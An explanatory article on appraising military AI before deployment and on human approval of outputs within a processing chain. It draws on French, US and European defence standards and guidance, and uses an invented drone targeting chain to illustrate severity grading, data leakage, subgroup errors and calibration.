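# Expert appraisal of algorithms before deployment and human validation inside the processing chain

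## What the two safeguards are and how they fit together

Expert appraisal and human validation are two safeguards against errors in artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose failure can kill, injure or cause severe damage. In expert appraisal, qualified people examine the algorithm and the system around it before it enters operations, and judge whether it is fit for a stated use. In human validation, a person approves or rejects the system's output during use, and the next stage does not start without approval. Aviation, medicine and public administration have versions of both. Defence raises the hardest questions about them because the last stage may be an attack.

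Both safeguards address the difficulty of inspecting an algorithm that has learned from examples. It contains no list of rules to read, so people have to study its behavior by giving it inputs and looking at the outputs, and they can't try every input. In an appraisal before deployment, experts learn as much as they can from a limited number of trials. Human validation during processing offers a chance to catch some of what the trials missed.

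### Several meanings of "validation"

"Validation" was first an engineering term. Engineers use "verification" for checking that a system meets its written specification, and "validation" for checking that it meets its users' need in its real conditions of use. A system can pass one and fail the other. For example, software that flawlessly recognises tanks in daylight photographs, as its specification requires, passes verification but fails validation if the unit that receives it works mostly at night. Human validation, by contrast, is a decision about one output on one occasion. A system that passed engineering validation years ago may still need a person's approval every time it proposes a target.

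The same guidance often covers both kinds of validation. In *Developing and training an algorithm*, France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, calls for tests of the algorithm and of the whole system under representative conditions, to allow "a comprehensive validation of the processing", which is validation in the engineering sense. In the same checklist, the CNIL asks developers whether they have identified the situations in which outputs are not reliable enough, and whether a safety mechanism deals with them, for instance by handing control to a human operator. This item closely resembles human validation, though the CNIL does not call it validation.

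Machine-learning developers use "validation" in another sense. They divide their data into a training set, a validation set and a test set. CFTL's *Atelier Technique Entrainer evaluer et tester une Intelligence Artificielle fiable* (2023), a French course on testing AI, lists this division among the steps of a project. Developers usually use the validation set to compare versions of a model and adjust its settings. A supplier who offers a "validated model" may therefore mean only that the developers completed this routine step, which gives a buyer no information about how the model performs in the field or whether a person will check its output.

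### An invented surveillance chain

An example helps to keep these terms apart. The following surveillance chain is invented, and so are all its figures.

A drone captures images of a region. Detection software draws a box around everything that looks like a vehicle, and classification software labels each box military or civilian. Prioritisation software ranks the military vehicles by the threat they pose. Recommendation software then proposes a target, a weapon and a time of attack. After the strike, damage assessment software compares before and after images to estimate what the strike hit. The chain handles 10,000 vehicles a day, of which 100 are military and 9,900 civilian.

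This is a processing chain, an ordered series of stages from sensor data to action, in which each stage uses the output of the one before. Errors therefore carry forward. If the detector misses a vehicle, the classifier never receives it, and no later stage can correct the omission. If the classifier labels a vegetable lorry as military, the prioritisation software ranks it as a military lorry. Errors can also re-enter the chain. If damage assessment lists a destroyed vehicle as intact, the wreck may return to the target list the next morning, when rescuers or neighbours may be standing around it.

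A person could give approval at several points in this chain. An analyst could confirm each military label before the vehicle enters the ranking, or an officer could approve each recommendation before a strike. Experts can likewise appraise one stage or all of them.

### The algorithm, the system, and the system with its operators

An appraiser needs to consider the safety of more than the algorithm. In the invented chain, the algorithm is the classifier, which takes an image and returns a label. The system also includes the camera, the data link that compresses the image, the map beneath it and the screen that displays the label. The system with its operators also includes the analyst, the length of her shift, the time she has for each vehicle and the rule about who may overrule whom. A classifier that does well on sharp images in a laboratory may do badly on the compressed ones that the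 data link delivers. A good system may still produce bad decisions if the analyst has four seconds per vehicle.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, draw a similar distinction for agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by choosing and using tools. They separate the model from the agent (the model plus its memory, its tools and the loop that runs it), and both from the deployed system, which combines agents and human operators within an organisation. They argue that some behaviour emerges only in the deployed system, and that testers cannot trace it to any one component. Fielding such a system also changes who decides what and who knows what, which can alter the human-machine team's performance even when the technology stays the same. Their study leaves out classical machine learning, and so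 does not cover the invented classifier. But the same reasoning applies, so evidence about the classifier alone is weak evidence about the analyst and the classifier together.

### Testing, evaluation and the decision to field

Richard and colleagues distinguish testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system, so passing tests does not by itself settle whether to use it. Testing generates data about the system's behaviour under stated conditions. Evaluation means judging those data against stated criteria. Whoever decides whether to field the system (the "determination to field") weighs that judgment alongside operational need, cost and schedule, and accepts the risk that remains. This authority typically sits outside the test organisation.

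The invented chain shows why the split between testing and evaluation matters. Suppose that testers run two classifiers on one day's images, already knowing the true identity of each vehicle, and that both label 99 per cent of the vehicles correctly. This test result does not show whether either classifier is any good. One labels every vehicle civilian, which is correct for 9,900 of the 10,000 vehicles but misses all 100 military ones. The other finds all 100 military vehicles but mislabels 1 per cent of the civilian ones, so 99 of the 199 vehicles on its "military" list are civilian. Only an evaluator with a criterion, such as the largest tolerable number of civilian vehicles on the list, can tell these cases apart or reject both.

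Even then, the decision remains open. An authority might accept the second classifier for choosing where to point another camera, where a mistake wastes a few minutes of flight, but refuse it for recommending strikes. The risk that somebody has to accept depends on the use, even when the test data and measured error rate are the same.

Expert appraisal covers testing and evaluating a system, then judging whether it is fit for a stated use. Appraisers may connect that judgment to its evidence with an assurance case, which contains claims about the system, evidence that bears on them, and an argument for why evidence gathered under test conditions supports a claim about the system once it is deployed. Richard and colleagues regard the argument as the weak part of the case for agents, because a file can contain proper claims and evidence without giving a good reason to think the evidence supports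 the claims.

### The French Defence Ethics Committee's opinion

The French Defence Ethics Committee, whose eighteen members the armed forces minister nominates to advise on ethical questions in defence, clearly calls for both safeguards. The minister asked it about military AI, and after interviewing civilian and military figures and visiting units, it replied in January 2025 with nine principles and twelve recommendations. The official English text is the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, where the recommendations are called "guidelines". The European Union's AI Act excludes military systems, which the Committee considers right, so the French armed forces cannot simply rely on the duties the Act places on civilian developers.

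Principle 7 demands appraisal of every system that incorporates AI. The system must have clearly defined uses, and somebody must have tested, verified and validated it for those uses, or even certified it. These checks need review as the system and its applications change, at a frequency that suits the stakes. The Committee's French original, *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, has "validés", where the English version from the French Ministry of the Armed Forces has "approved". An English reader could take "approved" to mean a person's approval of an output, or an authority's permission to use the system. Next to "tested" and "verified", the French word more naturally means engineering validation. Elsewhere in the same opinion, the Committee lists "validation support" among the technical factors that bear on human control, and there the phrase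 seems to mean help for the operator who has to judge a result.

Principle 7 depends heavily on defined uses. Appraisers can't assess a vehicle classifier in general, but they can examine its use on images from a given camera, at given heights, over given terrain and in given weather, against an adversary who does or does not camouflage his lorries. Their judgment covers only these declared operating conditions.

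In recommendation 2 the Committee asks for assessment "at the appropriate level", with requirements in proportion to the expected benefits and the risks to be avoided. Its own examples carry very different risks. Rora identifies a spare part from a photograph, and an error may delay a repair. DeMAIA helps the crew of a Griffon armoured vehicle keep watch through six cameras by putting a red rectangle around equipment or people up to three kilometres away, and a person it fails to mark may be about to fire on the crew. Applying one standard to both would waste effort if it were strict enough for DeMAIA, and would be dangerous if it were only strict enough for Rora. The Committee offers no scale for setting the requirements, so those who apply the recommendation must largely rely on their own judgement.

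It does name three criteria for a review of dependability:

- Conformity ("compliance" in the English text) means that the results match the purpose of the design and the system's specification, and that the specification meets the users' needs. Verification and engineering validation both fall under this heading.
- Transparency means that designers, commanders and users each have facts that let them understand how and why a result came about. The Committee wants documentation of the system's purpose, methods, training and test data, the responsibilities in design and use, and the likely consequences of use.
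- Robustness means that the system does its job reliably and precisely when something unexpected happens, such as an enemy attack, misuse, or data unlike those in its training. It also covers what follows a failure: whether the system drops into a degraded mode, and whether it recovers.

In the invented chain, conformity concerns the classifier's labels on ordinary days, while robustness concerns its labels when the adversary has painted his lorries white. Transparency matters to both safeguards because the documents that help an appraiser judge the classifier can also help the analyst recognise when to distrust it.

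A separate part of the opinion calls for human judgment when a system is in use. An AI system may supply information for a decision, the Committee wrote, but evaluating the risks and deciding "to accept or refuse them must remain human prerogatives". Operators and commanders keep the right to depart from the system's result, and the Committee treats their doubts as legitimate even when based on intuition. It does not require human approval at every stage. It accepts that some tasks must be automatic when attacks come in large numbers or time is short, and it leaves the level of automation to command's assessment of the situation. People therefore accept risk at two points, first when the responsible authorities decide to deploy a system after a legal review of its use, and again when a commander acts on what it produces.

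The pairing also appears outside France. Richard and colleagues report that the United States Department of War promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" when it launched Agent Network in June 2026, a programme to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders.

### Why neither safeguard replaces the other

Appraisal can cover only the situations that appraisers foresee. They test one version of a system, under conditions and with measures they choose, and their results apply to operations only as far as those choices resemble operations. Suppose the invented classifier has performed well in tests in every season and against several kinds of camouflage. A flooded village then borrows army lorries to move its inhabitants. The classifier correctly labels the lorries military, and the later stages recommend a strike on the convoy. No component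 has malfunctioned, so a better classifier would not help. An analyst who has read about the flood, or who notices mattresses on the roofs, can reject the recommendation.

The earlier examination is just as important when a careful person checks the results at the end of the chain. At ten seconds per vehicle, looking at 10,000 vehicles takes almost 28 hours for each day's images, so in practice the analyst looks only at what the software selects and never sees the vehicles that the detector missed. She also sees cases one at a time, so it is very hard for her to notice that the classifier mislabels, for example, one white pick-up in thirty. Appraisers with thousands of labelled images can measure such a pattern before it harms anyone.

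Multiplying the two safeguards' separate error rates can understate how many errors get through. The classifier puts 99 civilian vehicles a day on the military list. If the analyst catches nine in ten of these errors, about ten get through; if she catches only half, about fifty do. A catch rate of nine in ten measured on ordinary images may not hold for the images that misled the classifier, because she looks at the same picture, and a shadow or a tarpaulin that confuses the software may well confuse her too. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision, can lower the rate further. *Contrôle humain, décisions hybrides* (Barot, 2024) counts users' misplaced trust among the obstacles to the human intervention that the law requires in some algorithm-aided decisions. A person adds most protection when she has information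 that the software lacks, such as the news of the flood.

The design of each safeguard also depends on the other. Appraisers have to find out where the classifier is unreliable before anyone can sensibly send those cases to a person, and the CNIL's checklist follows this order. The appraisers should also examine how that person works. Richard and colleagues warn against assuming that an operator's presence amounts to human oversight, and the French Committee recommends ergonomic studies in real operating conditions, including degraded ones. For the invented chain, that would mean measuring how many of the 99 wrongly listed vehicles an analyst rejects near the end of a night shift, on the actual screen and at the actual pace. The Committee also wants operators to report errors that occur in use, with their context. The analyst who stopped the strike on the borrowed lorries could then report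 the error to the appraisers, whose test images included no evacuation.

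## Deciding how much scrutiny a function needs

The French Defence Ethics Committee wants requirements to be proportionate to risk but gives no scale for setting them. The United States military has one. Its safety engineers assess what harm each function of a system could do and how much control the software has over that harm, then use a table to look up how much analysis and testing the software needs. The table predates most military machine learning and fits it imperfectly, but a project team that uses it must justify examining one function in more depth than another.

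### Tracing failures to harm

Engineers start with hazard analysis, working out how each function could fail and tracing each failure to the people it could hurt. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, 2018), a guide for US defence projects, describes the steps.

Analysts first break the system into parts and list every function, including any that the parts can perform but the specification doesn't mention. Commercial components often have some. They then consider four ways in which each function could fail. For the classifier in the invented surveillance chain, the list might look like this:

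- No output: the classifier returns no label for a rocket launcher, which stays off the target list and fires on a nearby camp.
- Wrong output: it labels a vegetable lorry military, and a strike kills the driver.
- Output out of sequence: it runs before other software has aligned the image with the map, so a correct label lands on the vehicle next door.
- Output at the wrong time: the label "military" arrives twenty minutes late, when the tank has left and a bus has stopped in its place.

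The analysts then rate the severity of each consequence on the scale in the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known to engineers as MIL-STD-882E. "Catastrophic" covers death, permanent total disability and losses of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, and losses of $1 million to $10 million. An injury that causes the loss of at least one working day is "marginal", and a lesser one is "negligible". A function takes the rating of its worst consequence, regardless of its likelihood or any safeguards. The services' guide classes the function as safety-critical if that rating is catastrophic or critical.

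Tracing can change an engineer's view of which functions matter. A wreck wrongly listed as intact can lead to a second strike that hits rescuers, so damage assessment gets the same rating as the classifier, even though it looks like paperwork because it happens after the first strike.

On this scale, however, one death and a hundred deaths are both catastrophic, the top rating, so nearly every function in a chain that ends in a strike gets that rating. Severity ratings distinguish the strike chain from a spare-parts catalogue, but they are little help in ranking the functions within the chain.

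A list of failures also misses accidents in which nothing fails, such as the strike on villagers in borrowed army lorries. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) proposes adding system-theoretic process analysis to cover these accidents. Analysts start with the losses that the people affected, including non-combatants, want to avoid. They map who or what controls each process, then look for commands that would be unsafe in a particular situation. A command can be unsafe if it is given, if it is not given, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. In the convoy example, giving the order to strike is unsafe even though the classifier's label was right. Mutuel, who works in the safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command, reports that an analysis of this kind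 for the Army's future vertical lift aircraft found missing interfaces and produced new test cases. Mutuel does not consider the method a complete solution.

### From severity to required work

MIL-STD-882E dates from May 2012, and the Department of Defense amended it with Change 1 on 27 September 2023. In *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. An edition F would follow if the group recommended one and the Defense Standardization Council approved it. None seems to have appeared by mid-2026. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists edition E with Change 1 as the current version, and AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence procurement, also lists edition E.

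Change 1 matters for targeting systems. The 2012 text defines a "mishap" as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage, which left room to argue that a strike carried out as ordered was not a mishap even if it hit the wrong people. According to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm and listed mitigating it among the requirements a project may have to meet. The plan behind the change called for features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. None of the changes Hales lists affects the software tables, so the matrix below follows the 2012 text.

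For hardware, engineers combine the severity of an accident with its probability. The Department of Defense does not rely on this method for software, because historical data can't show how often a function written for one application will fail. When engineers still need a number, they may have to assume that the software will fail. Fault trees are diagrams that derive the chance of an accident from the chances of its causes. A presentation from NDIA, the US defence industry association, quotes a rule that software errors in these diagrams must have a probability of one unless analysis or other assurance supports a lower figure. If a wrong strike requires both a wrong label and an officer who misses it, this rule makes its estimated probability equal to the officer's miss rate. A learned classifier has a measured error rate, but only for its test conditions.

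The standard therefore replaces probability with the software's degree of control. Each number in the matrix is a criticality index, and an index of 1 requires the most work.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no chance for anyone or anything to detect a fault and step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
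| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that somebody or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant, independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
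| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety-significant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the project must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. At index 2 it no longer has to analyse the code, and at index 3 it no longer has to analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further once safety engineers have confirmed that the function doesn't affect safety.

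A project can leave the work undone, but it must record the resulting risk. If it skips index 1 tasks, the programme manager must either fund them or prepare a formal assessment for somebody to accept a high risk. It must record the risk as serious if it skips index 2 tasks and as medium if it skips index 3 tasks. Grading a function too leniently therefore reduces the work and also understates the risk of any shortfall.

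The control categories also have some civil use, and appear in *AC 450.141-1* (2020), a circular from the US civil aviation regulator, the FAA. But they only determine how much scrutiny a function needs. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises MIL-STD-882E for doing little to define mitigation strategies matched to risk, and uses ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, to fill the gap.

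### The surveillance chain, with and without a person

Suppose first that whenever the classifier labels a vehicle military, the later stages choose a weapon and launch it, and nobody can intervene. The worst consequence is death and the software is autonomous, so the index is 1. If an officer has thirty seconds to cancel each launch, the software may move to category 2, but at the highest severity the index is still 1, so the chance to cancel saves the project no work.

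If an officer must complete the command before anything launches, the process includes human validation as defined in the previous section, and this can bring the software into category 3. In that case, the index is 2 and the project no longer has to analyse the code.

Dropping this analysis saves real effort for conventional software, but a learned classifier's code contains no list of rules to read, so dropping it there saves little effort and loses little evidence. Indices 1 and 2 both require in-depth safety testing, which provides most of the evidence about a classifier. It is more worrying that even index 1 has no explicit task for examining the training data. Mutuel includes data and training among the areas of safety concern for AI, and reports that the Army command has begun adapting its own rules on severity, software control and rigour.

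### When the human step earns the lower index

Category 3 requires more than an approval button. Its definition assumes "redundant sources of safety-significant information" and a response within the time the situation allows. An officer who sees only the image that misled the classifier has no second source, so the software belongs in category 2 at best, and the index goes back to 1.

Suppose instead that the officer can call a liaison officer who knows where local authorities are moving people, which gives her a source that doesn't depend on the drone's camera. This protects the villagers in the borrowed lorries, but may not protect a farmer whose lorry looks like a missile carrier. Since category 3 requires safeguards for each hazardous condition, the project has to state what the officer could know about each hazard. Where software only informs a critical decision, the definition requires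 several safeguards per hazard, so an officer with a telephone may still not be enough.

Time is just as restrictive. If each call takes ten minutes, checking all 199 vehicles on the daily "military" list would take more than 33 hours, while checking a dozen proposed strikes would take two. The officer can therefore support a claim to category 3 for the strikes but not for the labels. Even for the strikes, the matrix only accounts for a person's opportunity to catch an error, so whether people actually catch such errors still has to be measured.

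A non-mandatory appendix to the standard gives rough guidance on how much one person's approval reduces risk. It rates a defect left in the software by how many independent interlocks or human actions still stand between it and a catastrophic or critical accident. The risk is high with none, serious with one, medium with two and low with three. If testers know that the classifier mislabels white pick-ups and only the officer's approval prevents a strike on one, the risk is serious. Adding a second officer at the same screen would seem to lower it to medium, but the two officers are hardly independent barriers because they rely on the same picture.

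The Department of Defense also ranks ways of reducing risk, placing design changes, engineered devices and warnings above a last group of procedures, training, signs and protective equipment. It advises against relying on that last group alone for catastrophic and critical hazards. An instruction to check each target carefully therefore deserves little credit. A circuit that blocks launch until the officer has recorded an answer from a second source deserves more, although the officer can still record a careless answer.

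### Grading by the person's role

Aviation also grades machine learning by what the person does. In the version Mutuel presents, a level 1 system assists a person by augmenting what they can do (1A) or helping with decisions (1B). Level 2 is teaming, divided into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). At level 3, advanced automation, the system makes decisions or takes actions that a person can override (3A) or cannot (3B). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has used the same three levels for machine learning in civil aviation.

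The scale divides working arrangements more finely than the control categories do. It separates help with a decision from shared work on it, which affects what training the operator needs and what the screen should show. It also separates 3A from 3B, and Mutuel expects the Army to receive requests to release systems up to 3A. When somebody could die, the matrix would give both 3A and 3B index 1.

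Used alone, though, the scale could mislead a buyer. Software that helps an officer choose whom to strike and software that helps her choose a route to the canteen are both at level 1B, near the bottom. The level doesn't account for how serious the consequences could be or whether she has another source of information. A project needs to consider both before it uses the level to decide how much scrutiny a function needs.

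### The "decision support" label

A supplier may call a targeting system "decision support" and argue that it needs only light scrutiny because it only advises and can't kill anyone without an officer's decision. The argument has some merit. An analyst who weighs a label against radio intercepts and a patrol's report is less likely to be misled by the classifier's errors, and such safeguards earn credit in the matrix. Appraisers would also have less time for the classifier if every map display needed the work required at index 1.

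The standard doesn't exempt advisory software entirely. Category 5 excludes anything that provides safety-significant information, so software that recommends targets can't be placed in it. But suppliers can still exploit the wording in other ways. The Department of Defense defines a safety-critical function as one whose failure "will directly result" in a catastrophic or critical accident, and a supplier can claim that the result isn't direct because an officer makes the decision. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities leave out "directly" and define the function by the severity of its consequences, which is much harder to evade.

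A supplier could also reduce scrutiny through category 4, which covers information "of a safety-related nature". The standard reserves "safety-related" for marginal and negligible accidents. Read literally, this keeps a system that proposes human targets out of category 4. But the matrix has a cell for category 4 at catastrophic severity, with index 3, and a supplier who gets a targeting system into that cell avoids analysis of both its design and its code.

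It is better to classify software by the influence its output actually has. In the invented test, the classifier labelled 9,801 vehicles civilian. No analyst looked at any of them, so the classifier's label was in effect the decision, however the contract describes the software. On another day, one of those vehicles could be a rocket launcher. The prioritisation software only sorts a list, but if the officer has time for only the first twelve entries, its ranking determines which entries she considers.

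The software's influence on the officer is harder to measure for the entries that she does see. A high approval rate is weak evidence of influence by itself, because she should approve nearly everything on a nearly perfect list. On the invented list, where 99 of 199 vehicles are civilian, the same rate would mean that the software was in effect choosing the targets. Testers can learn more by counting how often she rejects entries they know to be wrong, and by asking what she could decide if the screen were blank.

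Engineers assign the control category before deployment, but much of the software's influence depends on who later uses it and how tired they are. One cautious option is to assume the worst case for control that the operating conditions allow, as analysts already do for severity. The project could then claim a lower index only after trials with real operators.

Software's influence can change even when its code does not. Suppose a unit buys the classifier only to point a second camera. The severity is negligible, the software is at most influential and the index is 4. Two years later, somebody feeds the same labels into a targeting chain, though the product may still be called "decision support". The standard calls for reassessing control categories when old software joins a larger system of systems. Here the index would rise to 2 if the officer has independent information and time, or to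 1 if she does not.

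## What the appraisers examine

A criticality index sets how much analysis and testing a function needs, but it is little help in examining software trained on examples. An annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) gives more guidance, in a ten-step process that runs from the first idea for a military AI system to its monitoring in service. The agency supports defence cooperation between EU member states. Its working group, which included ministries, universities and manufacturers such as Airbus, Thales and MBDA, offered the work as "food for thought", so suppliers do not have to follow it.

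### The ten steps and a police alternative

Each step, or level, ends with a review.

| Level | Main work | Data | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Study the literature and the mathematics | None needed | The research leader judges the hypotheses, and the military may take part |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | Run small experiments on the model's properties | A real or synthetic sample | Researchers and military specialists check scientific rigour |
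| 2. Proof of principle | Try the model in simulated settings and write formal requirements | Public or simulated data | Results must support the research claims and be reproducible |
| 3. System development | Write sound prototype code | Much as at level 2, with dedicated test sets | AI and engineering experts check software practice and version control |
| 4. Proof of concept | Demonstrate real applications | Real, representative data | Benefits, assumptions, limits and data quality |
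| 5. Capability | Make the model a module of a larger application | As at level 4, with more users | Earlier checks must be complete, and developers must justify their test scenarios |
| 6. Application | Bring the code up to product quality | Added data, including negative examples | Code, requirements and data pipelines |
| 7. Integration | Connect the product to military systems | A fixed "golden" reference set | Data pipelines and test suites |
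| 8. System ready | Show that the final form works in expected conditions | Automatic logging | All specifications, then whether and when to deploy |
| 9. Monitoring | Watch for declining performance | Logs of inputs and outputs | Owners and stakeholders return to it periodically |

The levels closely follow a civil scheme, in places word for word. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapted NASA's scale of technical maturity to machine learning, with examples from medical diagnosis, consumer products and particle physics. Lavin and colleagues thought NASA's process excessive for most machine learning and designed a leaner one. Whether a lean process is enough for a weapon is an open question. The European Defence Agency added military reviewers at the early levels and stricter rules on choosing test scenarios. The paper also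 gives a useful rule for processing chains: a system is only as mature as its least mature part. If a level 8 classifier feeds level 4 recommendation software, the whole system is at level 4.

The ten steps assume that reviewers can follow a system's development. Often they first see it when a supplier offers it for sale. The College of Policing's *Validation and verification*, guidance for British police forces, suits that situation better. A force must test any machine-learning tool on its own data, even if others have tested it. It audits the tool for bias, checks whether staff can predict and explain its outputs, tests its security and measures its performance on data it was not trained on. A few users then try the tool in real conditions without letting its outputs affect the public. The force must lock the model before this trial, because a model that keeps learning could change during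 the test.

The European Defence Agency covers data pipelines, hardware and integration in more depth, while the College of Policing gives more practical advice on measuring errors and examining a product someone else built. Neither sets a pass mark. Appraisers of a military classifier bought from a supplier need guidance from both.

### The specification and the operating conditions

Appraisers start with the specification, the hazard analysis and a description of how the unit will use the system. They look for untestable requirements and for conditions the documents omit. For example, "Reliably recognises military vehicles" is untestable. A usable requirement names the vehicle types, the declared operating conditions and the maximum acceptable number of errors of each kind.

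*End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, from the manufacturer Thales, recommends that engineers describe these conditions twice, once based on the system's purpose and once based on the data they have. Comparing the two descriptions can reveal, for example, that the unit expects to fly all winter but the images stop in October.

Nobody can test every combination of conditions, so the European Defence Agency wants developers to group them into scenarios. An expert proposes a cause of dangerous errors, and testers look for evidence of that cause before using it to group cases. Suppose an expert thinks the invented classifier mistakes lorries for missile carriers when dust hides their cargo. Testers can compare its errors on dusty and clear images of the same lorries. If the expert is right, "hidden cargo" becomes a scenario that also covers tarpaulins and overhanging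 trees.

By level 5, the developers must explain why they chose their critical and borderline scenarios and analyse the risks of those they did not test. This analysis is especially valuable to whoever later has to accept the remaining risk. The list of scenarios also goes out of date quickly. In its main white paper, the European Defence Agency contrasts civil aviation, where operating conditions change slowly and by agreement, with war, where an enemy changes them on purpose.

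### The data

To examine the data, appraisers need the images, the instructions given to labellers, and records of each image's source and any alterations. Images from peacetime exercises may show only clean vehicles parked in rows. Counting the images for each declared condition exposes such gaps.

Labelling errors are harder to find because they affect the test as well as the training. If the annotators labelled a type of crane as a rocket launcher, the classifier will learn the mistake and the test will count it as correct. Appraisers can ask a second team to label a sample without seeing the first team's answers, and can check some labels against other evidence, such as a patrol's report.

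The European Defence Agency describes military data as scarce, incomplete and quick to become obsolete. It accepts synthetic data at the early levels but requires real data at level 4. It also warns of hidden feedback loops, in which a system influences the data that later train it. If the surveillance unit retrains its classifier only on vehicles that analysts have confirmed as military, the vehicles the classifier missed will never enter the training set, so it will keep missing them.

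Leakage occurs when information from the test set gets into the training. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the body that sets European space standards, defines test data as independent of the training data. This independence is hard to achieve with drone video, because twenty seconds of film at 25 frames a second gives 500 nearly identical pictures of one parked lorry. If developers put a random fifth of the frames in the test set, about 400 pictures of the lorry will be in the training set, and the classifier can do well on the other 100 by memorising the lorry.

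Appraisers can search for near-duplicates, then divide the data again by place and date so that all the frames from one flight are in either the training set or the test set. If the classifier scores 98 per cent with the first division and 85 per cent with the second, the lower figure is a better guide to its performance in a new valley. Developers can also leak information from the test set into the model by adjusting it each time they see its test results. Appraisers therefore need a test set that the developers have never seen.

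### Errors by subgroup and condition

The College of Policing tells forces not to judge predictions of rare events by accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct. The invented classifier that labelled every vehicle civilian scored 99 per cent by that measure. The College recommends precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of vehicles on the military list that are military, and recall is the share of all military vehicles that reach the list. The other classifier had perfect recall, but with 100 military vehicles on a list of 199, its precision was about 50 per cent.

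ECSS also describes the F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall. As a rule of thumb, it advises developers to aim for more than 0.9 and discard anything under 0.8. The second classifier scores 0.67, so it would fail, although it might be adequate for pointing another camera. ECSS accepts that the tolerable score depends heavily on the use. F1 also gives equal weight to a missed rocket launcher and a wrongly listed lorry, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether to field a targeting system.

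An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose that 900 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles are white pick-ups, and that the classifier wrongly lists 30 of them and 69 of the other 9,000. The overall error rate for civilian vehicles is 1 per cent, but white pick-ups are more than four times as likely as other civilian vehicles to be wrongly listed. If one community drives most of the white pick-ups, its members face much of the danger.

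Appraisers find such patterns by dividing the test data into groups and comparing the results. The College warns that the group at risk need not be a minority in the population. A tool trained on domestic abuse cases may work badly for male victims because few of them appear in the data. The CNIL asks developers whether they have looked for correlations between errors and any variable in the data. For the classifier, those variables include vehicle type, light, height and camera. It may do well on pick-ups overall and at dusk overall but fail on pick-ups at dusk. Each further division leaves fewer test images in each group, which limits what appraisers can conclude about the smallest groups.

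### Whether the confidence scores are right

Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each label. The scores are well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the labels given 80 per cent confidence are correct, and likewise at other levels. Suppose that the 199 vehicles on the invented military list divide as follows:

| Reported confidence | Vehicles | Actually military | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
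| 95 per cent | 60 | 57 | 95 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 100 | 40 | 40 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 39 | 3 | 8 per cent |

The scores are accurate in the top row and far too high in the other two. This matters if the unit uses them to decide which labels a person should check. With a referral threshold of 30 per cent estimated risk of error, the analyst receives only the 39 vehicles in the bottom row. Their labels include 36 of the 99 errors, so the other 63 pass without her review.

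Developers can correct the scores by replacing each one with the share of classifications at that score that were correct in tests. The middle row then gets 40 per cent confidence, and the same threshold sends the analyst 139 vehicles, including 96 of the 99 errors. The classifier is no better at telling a lorry from a launcher, but the analyst now has a chance to catch most of its mistakes.

Good calibration isn't enough, though. A classifier that gave all 199 vehicles a score of 50 per cent would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which to check. Calibration can also fail when the unit moves. In a district with a tenth as many military vehicles, the top row would contain about six of them and still about three civilian ones. A score of 95 per cent would then be right about two times in three, even though the classifier and the appearance of the vehicles hadn't changed.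 Appraisers therefore need to check calibration separately for each declared condition.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A classifier with only two labels, military and civilian, must assign one of them to a snowplough even if its training data contained none. Appraisers test it on vehicles, weather and terrain that were absent from that data and check whether its confidence falls or whether other software flags the image as unfamiliar. The dangerous result is a wrong label with high confidence, since nothing would prompt a person to check the image.

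Testers can run some tests without knowing the right answer. At level 7, the European Defence Agency recommends metamorphic testing, in which testers change an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. For example, rotating an aerial picture by ten degrees shouldn't change the classification of a lorry from civilian to military. If it does, the testers have found a fault without having to identify the lorry. But this kind of test won't detect a classifier that is consistently wrong.

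### What explanation tools can show

A common explanation tool produces a heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that most affected the label. It can expose a bad shortcut. For example, if every military image in the training set came from one camera that printed the date in the corner, a heat map may show that the classifier relies on the date. Appraisers could then predict that the classifier will fail on images from another camera, and test that prediction.

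A heat map centred on the lorry is much weaker evidence. It shows which pixels influenced the classifier but not what the classifier has learned from them, which could be the shape of the chassis or just the shade of green. Different tools can also highlight different areas for the same label. A language model's written explanation of its answer may be plausible without describing how the model reached that answer.

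The European Defence Agency requires developers to test whether explanations faithfully reflect the model's decisions, and to base the tests on the tasks of the people who will use them. An appraiser can cover the area that an explanation highlights and see whether the label changes, then cover an equally large area elsewhere for comparison. The College of Policing's simpler test is to run the tool and ask staff to predict and explain its decisions. The predictions are more useful than the explanations, because people can usually think of a reason for a decision once they have seen it, even a wrong reason.

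### Deception, tampering and suppliers

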